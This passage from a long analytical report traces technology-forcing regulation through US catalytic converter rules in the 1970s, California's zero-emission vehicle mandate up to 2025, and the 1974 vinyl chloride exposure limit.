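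William Ruckelshaus, the first head of the EPA, rejected all five applications in May 1972. He accepted that no manufacturer had yet run a car for 50,000 miles within the limits, but he thought the technology was promising enough, and the remaining time long enough, to expect success.

### What a catalyst does

When petrol burns incompletely, it leaves carbon monoxide and unburned hydrocarbons. Nitrogen oxides form when the heat of combustion makes nitrogen and oxygen from the air combine. Engine adjustments therefore tend to reduce one kind of pollution while increasing the other, because hotter and more complete combustion leaves less carbon monoxide but produces more nitrogen oxides. A catalytic converter instead acts on the exhaust after it leaves the engine.

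In an oxidation converter, the exhaust flows over a surface coated with platinum or palladium. The metal speeds up these reactions without changing itself:

2CO + O₂ → 2CO₂

hydrocarbons + O₂ → CO₂ + H₂O

Both reactions need spare oxygen, and neither removes nitrogen oxides. To break those down, a catalyst has to take oxygen away from the nitrogen, for which rhodium works well:

2NO + 2CO → N₂ + 2CO₂

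If the exhaust contains spare oxygen, the carbon monoxide reacts with it instead of with the nitrogen oxide. Removing the nitrogen oxide therefore requires exhaust with very little oxygen, whereas the oxidation reactions need oxygen.

A three-way converter performs all of these reactions in one system, but only when the engine receives almost exactly the air it needs to burn its fuel. Dexter puts the ratio at about 14.5 parts of air to one of fuel. Slightly more air sharply reduces the removal of nitrogen oxides, and slightly more fuel does the same for the other two pollutants. An ordinary carburettor can't control the mixture that precisely as the car warms up, accelerates and slows down. The solution was a feedback loop, in which a sensor measures the oxygen left in the exhaust and a small computer adds or cuts fuel to correct the mixture.

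Both kinds of converter need unleaded petrol. Refiners had added lead to petrol since the 1920s to stop engines from knocking, and lead compounds coat the catalyst and disable it. In 1957, industry researchers thought it more practical to develop a catalyst that resisted lead than to take lead out of the exhaust. The eventual solution was unleaded fuel. The 1970 Act gave the EPA power over petrol as well as cars, and the agency required larger filling stations to sell an unleaded grade from July 1974. Ford had complained about the petrol in Engelhard's test, and this rule for oil companies removed that objection without any improvement in the catalyst.

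### From a known idea to a working product

The oxidation converter existed before 1970. Eugène Houdry, a French engineer known for his work on oil refining, designed catalytic converters for car exhaust in the early 1950s and received an American patent in 1956. Manufacturers already sold catalysts for other machinery, such as mining equipment. In 1957, the carmakers' researchers reported that oxidation catalysts were the most promising way to remove hydrocarbons, but warned not to expect them on cars soon. They listed lead, noise, heat, size and slow warm-up as problems. When the catalyst maker Universal Oil Products (UOP) proposed a three-way converter in 1973, chemists had known for some years that rhodium could remove nitrogen oxides.

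Nobody had a converter that would last 50,000 miles in ordinary use and that factories could make by the million. Developing one required work from several industries. Engelhard, UOP, W. R. Grace and Matthey Bishop worked on the catalysts, while Corning Glass Works and American Lava made ceramic parts to hold them. Ford chose a single ceramic block with channels through it, and GM chose a container of coated pellets. Walker made the metal cans. GM also built complete converters, which it sold to American Motors.

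By April 1973, six cars from GM's latest test fleet had completed 50,000 miles. Three still met the 1975 limits at that point, and two more almost did. "We are on a very steep learning curve," Starkman testified. The carmakers also reported many broken catalysts, and Chrysler claimed failure rates of up to 40%. But when EPA staff compared five melted or cracked units from Ford with fourteen intact ones, they found no statistically significant difference in how well the catalysts worked. Chrysler's test routine also deliberately overstressed the engine, and parts failed about ten times as often as in normal driving. The high failure rates are therefore weak evidence of what customers would have experienced, although the EPA's comparison was small.

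Honda designed an engine in which a pocket of rich fuel-air mixture near the spark plug ignites a much leaner mixture in the rest of the cylinder, which burns more completely than usual. In December 1972, the EPA certified that a Honda with this engine met the original 1975 limits without a catalyst. Ford and Chrysler both bought licences to use the design, which weakened their argument that the limits could not be met. But the certification did not show that Detroit could build ten million such cars by 1975. Ruckelshaus accepted that rotary, diesel and Honda-type engines could meet the limits but could supply only a fraction of demand in time.

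### The court ruling and the first delay

The American applicants appealed against the EPA's May 1972 refusal to suspend the limits. In *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus*, decided on 10 February 1973, the federal appeals court in Washington sent the case back to the agency. It held that wrongly refusing a suspension was riskier than wrongly granting one, because a refusal might halt car production and put people out of work. To refuse a suspension based on a forecast, the EPA had to show that its forecasting method was reliable. Congress had meant to set limits that existing technology could not meet, but the ruling required the agency to have strong evidence that the necessary technology would be ready in time.

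Ruckelshaus's staff worked through the test data again, adjusted results from cars that lacked the newest parts, and ran a quarter of a million calculations to allow for chance variation. They wanted figures in which they could be 95% confident:

| Manufacturer | Minimum share of sales able to meet the 1975 limits |
|---|---|
| GM | 93% |
| Ford | 55% |
| American Motors | 26% |
| International Harvester | 26% |
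| Chrysler | None |
| Whole industry | 66% |

Ruckelshaus did not think 66% was enough to satisfy basic demand for cars, but he called the manufacturing risk decisive. The industry had shortened its usual trials to be ready for 1975, and a fault in an untried production line could have stopped assembly everywhere at once. He would have discounted this warning if it had come only from the carmakers, but he was persuaded because Walker and W. R. Grace gave similar testimony even though they would lose sales from a delay.

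On 11 April 1973, Ruckelshaus suspended the limits for a year and set interim ones. Cars for California, about a tenth of the national market, had to meet 0.9 grams of hydrocarbons, 9.0 of carbon monoxide and 2.0 of nitrogen oxides. These were performance standards, which did not formally require any particular device. But the state had asked for a carbon monoxide limit of 17 grams, and Ruckelshaus chose the lower figure so that carmakers would need catalysts.

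In the other states, the limits were 1.5, 15 and 3.1 grams, which he expected manufacturers to meet on most models without catalysts. He had considered a single national limit that would require catalysts on some cars, but the least advanced firms might then have needed them on every car and the leaders on hardly any. The firms with the weakest engineering would have gained most of the experience with catalysts. Starting in California gave every firm a manageable number of catalysts to build. GM and Ford had proposed a similar approach.

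The outcome differed from his forecast. Chen and colleagues report that only about 15% of new 1975 model-year cars had no catalyst. GM fitted converters to its whole range, including small cars that didn't need them. Fuel economy had become important to buyers after the oil embargo of late 1973, and a converter let engineers tune the engine for efficiency and clean up the exhaust afterwards. GM had a strong reason to want this because its 1974 cars used more fuel than any other American manufacturer's.

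### The three-way converter and the limits of 1977

Ford and Chrysler asked Congress to freeze the 1974 limits for several years. GM told Congress that converters were ready and would save enough fuel to cover their price of about $150. In 1974, Congress kept the interim limits in place and moved the original hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits to 1977. Early in 1975, the head of the EPA, Russell Train, delayed those limits by another year because he feared that converters might emit dangerous amounts of sulphates, though they turned out not to.

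The nitrogen oxide limit narrowed the choice of technology. Chrysler was working on a "lean-burn" engine that used about 18 parts of air to one of fuel and controlled each spark electronically. The engine emitted less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons and used less fuel, but it could not by itself meet the nitrogen oxide limit for 1977. Chrysler postponed the engine's introduction to January 1976 and cut the first year's production from 200,000 cars to 65,000. Most other manufacturers were controlling nitrogen oxides by feeding some exhaust back into the engine and delaying the spark, which made cars use more fuel and less pleasant to drive.

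The three-way converter avoided that penalty, but no American carmaker took the lead with it. Early in 1975, GM's vice president for environmental affairs called it "a theoretical possibility". Engelhard developed the catalyst, and the German supplier Bosch provided the oxygen sensor and the fuel injection. Volvo and Saab put the system on sale. Dexter attributes their interest to rising Swedish wages and a strong currency, which raised the price of their cars in America and led them to look for a technical advantage.

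In June 1976, California's Air Resources Board published results for four Volvos, adjusted for 50,000 miles of wear. They emitted 0.20 grams of hydrocarbons per mile, 2.8 of carbon monoxide and 0.17 of nitrogen oxides, all within the limits Congress had set in 1970. The cars averaged 21.6 miles per gallon, better than the dirtier Volvos sold in the rest of the country. The board sent the results to Congress, which was debating further delays to the limits, and a senior Ford engineer dismissed the board's statement as "half a press release".

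Some of the objections were valid. The Volvo had a small four-cylinder engine, while many American cars had six or eight cylinders, and its fuel injection cost $150 more than a carburettor. The sensor lasted only 15,000 miles. Major components had to last 50,000, and the EPA apparently solved this problem by not classing the sensor as one. The catalyst contained one part rhodium to five parts platinum, but South African ore holds about one part to nineteen, so large-scale production risked exhausting the supply of rhodium.

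Congress relaxed the timetable again in 1977, but less than the industry wanted. It moved the deadline for full compliance to 1980 for hydrocarbons and to 1981 for carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides, and it loosened the nitrogen oxide limit to 1.0 grams. The table uses figures from Chen and colleagues and from Ruckelshaus's ruling.

| Grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
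|---|---|---|---|
| Car without controls | 8.7 | 90 | 3.4 |
| 1974 federal limit | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| 1970 Act, for 1975–76 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| 1975 interim, California | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| 1975 interim, other states | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| 1977–79 | 1.5 | 15 | 2.0 |
| 1980 | 0.41 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| 1981 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 1.0 |

Even the 1981 limits had exceptions. The EPA let about a third of petrol cars in 1981 and 1982 emit up to 7.0 grams of carbon monoxide, and small American manufacturers could apply for a nitrogen oxide limit of 2.0 grams. But GM and Ford began selling three-way systems in California with their 1978 models, and GM planned to fit them to all its American cars for 1981. Dexter thinks the limits stayed as strict as they did partly because a system that could be mass-produced was available.

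### Gerard and Lave's explanation

GM and Ford spent heavily on emission controls, but Chrysler did not. In *Implementing technology-forcing policies*, Gerard and Lave (2005) suggest that the credibility of enforcement explains the difference. Chrysler may have held back because it did not believe that regulators would enforce the Act, since Congress had restricted the EPA's options, according to the summary of their argument in *Innovation for a Low Carbon Economy* (Kohler, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2008).

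That restriction may have made the EPA either more or less credible. Lee and colleagues describe an earlier version of the argument, in which it made the EPA more credible because the agency could not grant long delays and carmakers would have to win them from Congress. But an agency that can only enforce a rule in full or suspend it for a year may be less credible if full enforcement would shut down a large company. GM and Ford could have found the EPA more credible and Chrysler less. All three faced the same agency and the same law, however, so credibility can explain the difference between them only if they judged it differently or had different amounts at stake.

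Chrysler behaved as if it expected a reprieve. Chen and colleagues report that its research spending on emission controls was only 10 to 16% of what GM and Ford spent. Chrysler sold roughly a third as many cars as GM and more than half as many as Ford, so it also spent less per car. Engelhard officials testified that Chrysler had dropped Engelhard as a supplier to punish it for saying publicly that converters worked, while Chrysler gave economic reasons for the switch. Ruckelshaus suggested that Chrysler might have failed to make the good-faith effort the Act required.

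Yet a smaller carmaker could have made the same choice while expecting firm enforcement, because it has fewer cars over which to spread the cost of research. Chrysler could also buy its catalysts, and it signed a contract with UOP. According to Dexter, it fitted them to 75% of its 1975 cars, compared with 70% at Ford. Chen and colleagues say that Chrysler relied on lean-burn engines in 1975 and 1976 and installed its first converters in 1977. Dexter's account is more plausible, because the lean-burn engine did not go on sale until January 1976. If he is right, holding back did Chrysler little harm, because outside suppliers had done much of the work.

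The suspension also gave Chrysler some reason to wait. Ruckelshaus had to judge whether the industry as a whole could satisfy demand, and Chrysler's score of zero lowered the total, which helped the case for a delay. The delay applied to every manufacturer, so Chrysler benefited along with its better-prepared rivals even though it had done little research. It still had to meet the interim limits.

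Ford does not fit the theory easily because it invested heavily and still lobbied for a freeze. It seems to have invested in case the lobbying failed. GM's motives changed as it invested. One observer estimated that it had spent about $215 million on oxidation converters by 1975. *Business Week* reported that GM had planned to put catalysts on some of its 1975 cars even if Congress froze the limits. By then, fuel economy and the need to recover its investment gave GM reasons to continue that did not depend on the EPA.

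Lee and colleagues object that Gerard and Lave assume the carmakers could develop suitable technology in the time allowed. They argue that how the technology was developed, and especially how carmakers and suppliers cooperated, needs study in its own right. The history of the three-way converter supports their argument. GM and Ford faced the same regulator over nitrogen oxides as over carbon monoxide, but suppliers and two small Swedish firms solved the nitrogen oxide problem first.

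Buyers would not pay for cleaner exhaust, so probably no company would have invested heavily without credible enforcement. But company size, the availability of outside suppliers and Chrysler's preference for a different engine explain at least as much of the difference between GM and Chrysler as enforcement does.

### Costs and results

The oxidation converter added about $110 to the sticker price of a 1975 car. In the estimates that Chen and colleagues collected, fuel and maintenance savings outweighed this expense, leaving the consumer $65 to $310 better off in 2002 dollars. Part of that saving arose because the converter let engineers undo some of the engine adjustments of 1973 and 1974, which had made cars use more fuel. A comparison with cars built before any emission controls would be less favorable.

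The three-way system was more expensive. GM's first version cost the company $165 to $185 per car, and GM added $100 of that to the price. Estimates of the total cost of emission controls on a 1981 car range from $875 to $1,350 in 2002 dollars. These totals are uncertain because electronic controls and fuel injection also made cars run better, so analysts have to decide how much of their cost to count as emission control. Chen and colleagues found no clear effect on car prices. One study they cite suggests that manufacturers absorbed the whole cost in the first year of a new standard and passed two-thirds of it on to buyers the next year.

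On the official test, a car that only just met the 1981 limits emitted 95% less hydrocarbon, 96% less carbon monoxide and 71% less nitrogen oxide than a car without controls. Cars in daily use could emit more, especially if owners filled them with leaded petrol. Emissions continued to fall under later standards, and in *Regulating Untaxable Externalities*, Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues find that emissions per mile from new American vehicles have fallen by more than 99% since standards began in 1967.

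The Act clearly caused carmakers to adopt the catalytic converter. American carmakers had known about converters since the 1950s and had declined to use them in 1964, even after California certified three. Converters first appeared on mass-produced cars when the interim limits took effect in 1975. GM fitted them even to cars that could have passed without them because fuel was expensive, but no car would have needed one without emission limits. California deserves part of the credit because its stricter limits created the first market for the three-way system.

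The evidence for development is nearly as strong. The deadline led carmakers to spend heavily on durability tests and production lines, and gave chemical and ceramics companies reason to expect a large market. UOP had begun its research in 1957 and Engelhard in 1964, before any federal limit, so the Act sped up work already in progress. Some of the technology the three-way system needed, above all cheap electronics, came from outside the car industry. The Act does not explain the development of that technology, but it gave engineers a reason to use electronics to control emissions.

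The basic inventions came before the Act. Houdry's patent is 14 years older, and the chemistry of the three-way converter was already known. The Act may have prompted inventions that made these ideas practical, and Lee and colleagues find that patents for emission controls rose under the federal standards.

The claim that costs fell is the weakest. The government projected that the investment cost per car would fall from $350 to about $240, in 1970 dollars, as manufacturers gained experience. In estimates compiled by Chen and colleagues, the cost of emission equipment instead rose to a peak in 1975 and a higher one in 1981, because each tightening of the limits required more equipment. The cost per car did not begin to fall until after 1981, when the limits stayed almost unchanged, and by 1994 it had fallen only slightly.

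## California's zero-emission vehicle mandate since 1990

In September 1990, the California Air Resources Board (CARB), which sets the state's vehicle rules, adopted two kinds of requirement for new cars. The first tightened exhaust limits over several years, and carmakers met it with petrol engines. The second required the largest carmakers to sell some cars with no exhaust emissions. CARB repeatedly weakened the second requirement before tightening it again, and in 2025 Congress voted to block the latest version.

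### The federal waiver

The Clean Air Act bars every state except California from setting its own emission standards for new vehicles. California had regulated cars before the federal government did, so in 1967 Congress let it continue if its standards were stricter than the national ones. The state must also show "compelling and extraordinary" circumstances, such as the smog in Los Angeles, and the EPA must grant a waiver for each new standard. Vergis and Mehta, in *Technology Innovation and Policy*, describe the waiver process as slow and its outcome as uncertain.

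Other states may adopt California's standards or the federal ones but may not write their own. New York, Massachusetts, Vermont and Maine adopted California's 1990 exhaust programme, and more states have joined since.

California has about 12% of the country's population, and each state that copies its rules gives carmakers more sales over which to spread the cost of a compliant design. Making a dirtier version for the remaining states also costs money, so a carmaker may prefer to sell the clean one everywhere. The law professor Ann Carlson argues in *How California's war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules made everyone's air cleaner* (Resilience, 2026) that California's market helped spread the catalytic converter in this way. Carlson and Burtraw observe in *Lessons from the Clean Air Act* (2019) that once California shows that a standard is feasible, the federal government often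 revises its own to match.

A sales quota has less influence on the wider market than an exhaust limit, which applies to every car and so changes a carmaker's main models. A carmaker can meet a small quota with one special model sold only where the law requires it. In 2014, Sergio Marchionne, then head of Fiat Chrysler, said that his company lost $14,000 on each electric Fiat 500 and that he hoped people wouldn't buy it.

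### The prototype and the quota

Shortly before 1990, CARB's staff studied battery cars and concluded that they showed little promise. Prototypes with lead-acid batteries, then the most practical type, typically travelled 90 miles on a charge and had a top speed of 60 miles per hour.

On 3 January 1990, GM unveiled the Impact, a two-seat electric prototype. GM's chairman, Roger Smith, said it could reach 60 miles per hour in eight seconds and travel 124 miles on a charge, but that owners would have to replace the batteries about every 20,000 miles, at a cost of $1,500. *The origin of California's zero emission vehicle mandate* (Collantes and Sperling, 2008) draws on about 50 interviews with people involved in the policy. Many of them remembered Smith's speech as a promise to sell electric cars by 1996, but press reports from the time show he was more cautious.

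Don Drachand, who ran CARB's vehicle emissions division, already believed California would eventually have to require cars without exhaust, because emission controls deteriorate as cars age and the state expected far more traffic. Driving the Impact gave him and his staff the confidence to propose a quota.

The full quota applied to seven companies that each sold at least 35,000 vehicles a year in California: Chrysler, Ford, GM, Honda, Mazda, Nissan and Toyota. Zero-emission vehicles had to make up 2% of each company's sales of cars and light trucks from 1998, 5% from 2001 and 10% from 2003. A company that fell short could buy credits from another or pay a fine of $5,000 per missing car. State law required technology-neutral rules, so the mandate did not mention batteries, but no other technology was close to meeting the requirement.

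CARB did less analysis than usual before adopting the mandate. Its staff estimated that an electric car would cost $1,350 more than a petrol one, or $3,500 more at most, apparently without counting a home charger. They did not study how many drivers would accept a short range and a long recharge. Andrew Wortman, a board member with an industry background, warned that owners would have to spend $3,000 to $4,000 on new batteries every 15 months. He moved to remove the mandate, but nobody seconded the motion.

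GM expected the Impact to account for about 0.5% of its sales, a quarter of the first quota. One industry interviewee complained that CARB had fixed a new technology, a volume and a schedule, and said, "You couldn't mandate all three." Yet the carmakers' opposition was fairly mild. The quota was eight years away, the exhaust limits were more urgent, and GM's senior managers expected to negotiate the percentages down. CARB had promised to review the rule every two years, which gave the company regular opportunities to do so.

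### The retreats

| Year | What CARB changed | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Removed the quotas for 1998–2002 but kept 10% for 2003 | Batteries offered too little range at too high a cost |
| 1998 | Let very clean petrol cars earn partial credit | Continued opposition from carmakers |
| 2001 | Split the 10% into 2% zero-emission cars, 2% advanced cars such as hybrids, and 6% very clean petrol cars | Batteries were still too expensive |
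| 2003 | Delayed the start to 2005 and let carmakers build a few hydrogen fuel-cell cars instead of many battery cars | Lawsuits by carmakers |
| 2008 | Revised the quotas again and ordered a redesign for 2015 onwards | Batteries and fuel cells were not ready for mass sale |

The 1996 change followed a report from an expert panel on batteries. According to Vergis and Mehta, the panel found that lead-acid and nickel-cadmium batteries would be available in time but would not satisfy buyers, and that better batteries would take another 15 years. That forecast was too pessimistic about nickel-metal-hydride batteries, which Toyota used in its electric RAV4 from 1997. It was good for lithium-ion batteries, since Nissan began selling the Leaf, one of the first mass-market cars to use them, in December 2010.

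In return for the relief, the carmakers agreed to put up to 3,750 battery cars on the road as a demonstration and to continue their research. GM leased about 1,100 EV1s, the production version of the Impact, then took back and scrapped most of them.

In 2001, CARB tried to make the rule easier to meet by giving hybrids credits that depended partly on energy efficiency. Only the federal government may regulate fuel economy, and GM and DaimlerChrysler sued on this ground. According to *California*, Transport Policy's reference page on the programme, an injunction stopped CARB from enforcing the 2001 version for the 2003 and 2004 model years. The litigation ended after CARB adopted the 2003 changes.

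### How the credits worked

The quota is a percentage of a carmaker's sales, but the carmaker fills it with credits, and one car can earn more or less than one credit. Greentech Media's *Why California Can Take Credit for the Coming EV Revolution* gives an example from the rules for 2015–2017. A company that sold 100,000 vehicles under a 14% requirement needed 14,000 credits. Some cars earned as many as nine credits each, so about 1,560 of them, less than 1.6% of sales, would have been enough.

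Partial credits increased the number of cleaner cars a company had to sell. A very clean petrol car earned a basic credit of 0.2, so a company that used such cars to meet six percentage points of its 10% requirement needed them to make up 30% of its sales. These cars accounted for much of what the programme achieved in its first two decades. Vergis and Mehta cite a state estimate that the mandate had brought more than a million of them, including hybrids, to market by 2010.

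Later rules still gave extra credit to cars with long range. For 2025, carmakers needed credits equal to 22% of their sales, but CARB's staff expected electric and plug-in hybrid cars to make up only about 15% of sales. Carmakers could also save surplus credits for later years.

Tesla, which sold only electric cars, profited from the mandate by selling credits to other carmakers. Capital & Main put its income from these sales at more than $500 million since 2009 and named Fiat Chrysler as a major buyer. Tesla later reported credit revenue of $2.76 billion for 2024 and about $2 billion for 2025, though these figures include credits from European, Chinese and federal schemes as well as California's.

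These payments work like the licence fee in the earlier two-carmaker game. Tesla, which had no petrol cars to protect, is the outside supplier. The original $5,000 fine limited what Tesla could charge.

### The Low-Emission Vehicle limits

CARB adopted the mandate as a small part of its Low-Emission Vehicle programme. The programme created four categories of car with progressively lower emissions, down to zero. Carmakers had to meet the zero-emission quota but could otherwise sell any mix of cars whose average emissions met an annual limit. The strictest category for cars with an engine, the ultra-low-emission vehicle, allowed 0.04 grams per mile of organic gases, roughly a tenth of the federal hydrocarbon limit described earlier.

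Collantes and Sperling report that both industry and CARB expected this limit to be very hard to meet. This strengthened the case for electric cars, because regulators thought petrol engines could not be improved much further. But in January 1995, Honda announced that it could build a petrol engine that met the limit at a reasonable cost. Miller and Solomon (2009) write in *A Brief History of Technology-Forcing Motor Vehicle Regulations* that American carmakers had criticised the limit as unrealistically expensive. After Honda's announcement, a Ford spokesperson said that probably every manufacturer had some vehicles that met it.

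Both requirements came from the same regulator in the same year and covered many of the same firms, so differences in the regulator's credibility cannot easily explain why one worked sooner. Engineers could meet the exhaust limits by improving catalysts and fuel control without making the car less useful to its owner, but the quota required a much better battery, which carmakers did not make themselves. The quota also depended on customers, who could still buy a petrol car if they disliked the electric one, whereas buyers in 1975 could not avoid the catalyst so easily.

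The success of the exhaust limits also weakened the original argument for the quota. Once new petrol cars emitted very little smog-forming pollution, replacing them with electric cars did little more to reduce smog. Dixon, Porche and Kulick (2002), in *Driving Emissions to Zero*, found that battery cars cost a great deal for each ton of pollution they avoided and that this was unlikely to change soon. The case for electric cars later rested more on climate change, which had played little part in 1990.

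### Studies of the mandate's effect

*Learning from California's Zero-Emission Vehicle Program* (Bedsworth and Taylor, 2007) found that the mandate had helped bring thousands of extremely clean cars to California, though by very different means than its creators had intended. The Public Policy Institute of California (PPIC, 2007), which published the study, reported that the mandate had little effect on the cost or performance of battery-electric technology in the private sector. It blamed the state for tying its goals to a single very advanced technology. When that technology fell short of expectations, the California Air Resources Board (CARB) had to make large changes, which left companies unsure how many electric cars they would need to sell.

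Patent data are more favourable to the mandate. Vergis and Mehta cite research done for CARB which found that American patents related to electric vehicles fell by about one a year before 1991, then rose by an average of 20 a year from 1992 to 1998. Another study they cite found that patents on battery cars levelled off in the late 1990s, while those on hybrids and fuel cells kept rising. The timing suggests that the mandate affected research, since battery patents slowed after CARB relaxed the quotas, but the mandate did not necessarily affect cost.

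Sierzchula and Nemet (2015), in *Using patents and prototypes for preliminary evaluation of technology-forcing policies*, asked whether regulators can tell, before a product reaches the market, if a technology-forcing rule is working. They studied the 21 largest carmakers from 1991 to 2013 and concluded that patents are a useful indicator if they cover carmakers' research worldwide. Looking only at American companies would miss a lot, because four of the seven companies under the original quota were Japanese. Regulators need to be particularly cautious with prototypes, since a company may build one to improve its image. GM built the Impact partly for that reason, and CARB treated the car as evidence of what the industry could sell.

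*Business Strategies of Incumbents in the Market for Electric Vehicles* (Wesseling, Niesten and colleagues, 2015) compared large carmakers that were subject to the full mandate with others that were not, to separate the mandate's effect from the general trend. In the 1990s, the regulated firms built up significantly more patents, partnerships and prototypes for electric cars, but they did not sell significantly more electric cars. The comparison covered only 15 firms, and the regulated ones had large sales in California, so they may have done more research even without the mandate. Still, the two groups no longer differed significantly after 2007, which would be surprising if size alone explained the earlier gap.

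Nissan, Renault and Mitsubishi sold the most electric cars from 2007 to 2011. They had below-average profits and strong electric technology, so they had a reason to try a new product and the means to make one. Of the three, only Nissan was subject to California's full mandate.

Wesseling, Farla and colleagues (2014), in *Car Manufacturers' Changing Political Strategies on the ZEV Mandate*, found that from 2000 to 2013 individual carmakers became less hostile to the mandate and lobbied more often to shape it to suit their own technology. Their trade associations continued to oppose it, so companies could benefit from a weaker rule without attacking it themselves.

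### Did the mandate start the electric-car industry?

The strongest evidence for the mandate concerns the 1990s. Vergis and Mehta report that battery developers told the 1995 panel the mandate had been crucial in attracting outside investment. In a survey of 134 members of CALSTART, a clean-transport organisation, 80% said the mandate had been at least somewhat important to their success during the decade. These firms stood to gain from the rule, but they also knew their own investors and customers. Hart, by contrast, writes that the mandate prompted a decade of lobbying and litigation but little new vehicle development.

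The lithium-ion battery, which eventually made electric cars practical, came from the consumer electronics industry. Sony began selling it in 1991 for video cameras, and sales of phones and laptops then paid for years of improvement. Tesla's first car, the 2008 Roadster, ran on thousands of small cells of the type used in laptops. Drachand's staff had expected the electronics industry to help, but had hoped for results much sooner.

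Governments elsewhere had their own reasons to support electric cars. Japan supported them partly because of energy concerns, although Vergis and Mehta cite evidence that California's rule revived Japanese work in the early 1990s. The US government and the three Detroit carmakers set up a joint battery research programme in 1991, which the mandate may have encouraged. Federal support grew much larger with the 2009 economic stimulus, and buyers could claim a tax credit of up to $7,500.

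China subsidised electric cars from 2009 and later introduced its own credit system, which drew on California's. By 2024, China accounted for nearly two thirds of the world's electric-car sales. European limits on carbon dioxide emissions also led carmakers to sell far more electric cars from 2020. Plug-in hybrid batteries cost more than $1,000 per kilowatt-hour in 2009. By 2025, the average battery pack cost $108 per kilowatt-hour, according to the research firm BloombergNEF. Most of that fall came while factories were expanding to supply China and Europe, so California's quota can explain only a small part of it.

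Even within California, the mandate's effect is hard to separate from that of other policies, because a sale may have depended on more than one of them. Legal Planet's *How Much Credit Can California Take for the Electric Vehicle Revolution?* (2023) points out that the state required carmakers to supply electric cars while paying customers incentives to buy them.

The mandate probably kept some companies working on electric cars when few customers wanted them, and it gave Tesla income when the company was small. It also gave other governments a model to copy. But GM built the Impact before the mandate existed, and its quota did not make batteries cheap, so saying that the mandate started the industry overstates its role.

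### The 2035 rule and the 2025 resolutions

In August 2022, CARB adopted a much stricter quota, requiring zero-emission vehicles to make up 35% of sales in the 2026 model year, 68% in 2030 and 100% in 2035. Plug-in hybrids, which still have an engine, could account for up to 20% of vehicles sold in 2035, according to Center for Jobs' *Electric Vehicle Sales Stall Out*. This time the technology already existed. About a quarter of new cars sold in California in 2024 were electric or plug-in hybrid, so the main uncertainty was whether enough other buyers would choose them.

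The EPA granted a waiver in December 2024, a month before Donald Trump returned to office. In May 2025, Congress passed resolutions against this waiver and two others for trucks. It used the Congressional Review Act, which lets simple majorities in both houses overturn a recent federal rule. The Government Accountability Office and the Senate's parliamentarian had both concluded that a waiver was not a rule under the Act. Trump signed the resolutions on 12 June, and California and ten other states sued the same day.

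Governor Gavin Newsom responded with an executive order that reaffirmed the state's goal. UC Davis (2025) lists several setbacks for that goal, including the loss of the waiver and of federal tax credits for buyers, which Congress ended effective October 2025. By April 2026, according to Carlson's article in Resilience, the federal government had also sued California to invalidate its sales mandates, and the state had set aside money to replace the tax credits.

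Carmakers had invested for a larger market than they now expected. Ford said in December 2025 that it would take charges of about $19.5 billion, mostly on its electric business, and stop making the fully electric version of its F-150 pickup. GM recorded charges of $7.6 billion on electric vehicles for 2025. California's rule was only one cause. Demand had grown more slowly than both companies had forecast, and the tax credit and federal emission rules affected the market in every state.

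GM was one of the largest sellers of electric cars in America, but it was not simply a victim of the change in policy, because in May 2025 it asked its office staff to lobby senators against the Californian rule. A company can invest early and still want relief if it expects to miss the next target.

An example with invented figures shows how a reversal penalises early compliance. Suppose a carmaker sells 10,000 more electric cars than its quota requires and loses $4,000 on each, or $40 million in total. If it can sell the resulting credits for $5,000 each, it ends up $10 million ahead. If the government cancels the quota first, the credits are worthless and the carmaker loses the whole $40 million. The extra sales are therefore profitable on average only if the chance of enforcement is above 80%. A rival that waits spends $50 million on credits if the quota survives and nothing if it is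 cancelled.

Relaxing a quota has a similar effect, because rivals then need fewer credits, which lowers the credit price. Vergis and Mehta report that frequent changes to the mandate made investment fluctuate, and that some companies had overinvested because they expected the standard to last.

A carmaker that complies early also loses less if it can use its investment for something else. Work on motors, control electronics and batteries for the electric cars of the 1990s later helped carmakers build hybrids. A factory designed for one electric model is harder to reuse, though Ford plans to convert part of its battery capacity to make grid storage units.

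## Safety mandates and failed mandates

The exhaust limits and the electric-car quota applied to many of the same companies, so they are a narrow basis for judging technology forcing. Six other mandates cover chemical plants, trucks, fuel and guns as well as cars, and several failed. These six are not a random sample, because uncontroversial rules are rarely well documented.

### Vinyl chloride

Vinyl chloride is a gas that factories turn into PVC, the plastic used for pipes, flooring and cable. In January 1974, the chemical company B. F. Goodrich told federal health officials that three workers from its PVC plant in Louisville, Kentucky, had died of an extremely rare liver cancer. More deaths soon came to light. In April, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, cut the exposure limit from 500 parts per million (ppm) of air to 50 ppm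 by emergency order. Four days later, a laboratory working for the manufacturers' trade association reported the same cancer in mice exposed to 50 ppm. In October, OSHA set a limit of 1 ppm averaged over eight hours, roughly the lowest level that instruments could detect.

There was no evidence that any plant had reduced vinyl chloride to 1 ppm. *OSHA Vinyl Chloride Standard Quotes*, a collection on the advocacy site Cry Wolf Project, includes statements by the Society of the Plastics Industry that none of its members could operate under the limit government health researchers wanted. Consultants working for the industry estimated that a shutdown would eliminate up to 2.2 million jobs, including those at the many firms that used PVC.

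OSHA's own consultant, Foster D. Snell, was nearly as pessimistic. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, quoted its forecasts in *Society of the Plastics Industry v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration* (1975). Snell thought engineering could bring average exposure down to 2–5 ppm in plants that made vinyl chloride gas and 10–15 ppm in plants that turned it into PVC. It estimated that reaching 2–5 ppm would raise the price of the gas from 7.41 to 7.69 cents a pound, or about 4%, and that reaching the lowest detectable level would raise it to 12.71 cents, or 72%.

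The court upheld the 1 ppm limit and told the manufacturers to have "more faith in their own technological potentialities". The companies had made similar predictions about the 50 ppm limit and then improved within weeks. Goodrich had already cut average exposure in several plants from 35–40 ppm to 12–13 ppm in about half a year. But the rule was less demanding than 1 ppm suggests, because employers could give workers respirators where engineering could not reach the limit. The court relied on this when it called the rule feasible. A plant that missed 1 ppm could therefore stay open if its workers used respirators, which were bulky, expensive and unpopular.

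Much of the exposure occurred when workers climbed into the reactors to chip plastic off the walls, and when gas left in the finished resin escaped later. Some companies already cleaned their reactors with machinery or high-pressure water, so others only had to copy them. Goodrich developed a process that stripped the leftover gas from the resin and recovered it for reuse, and licensed the process to other manufacturers.

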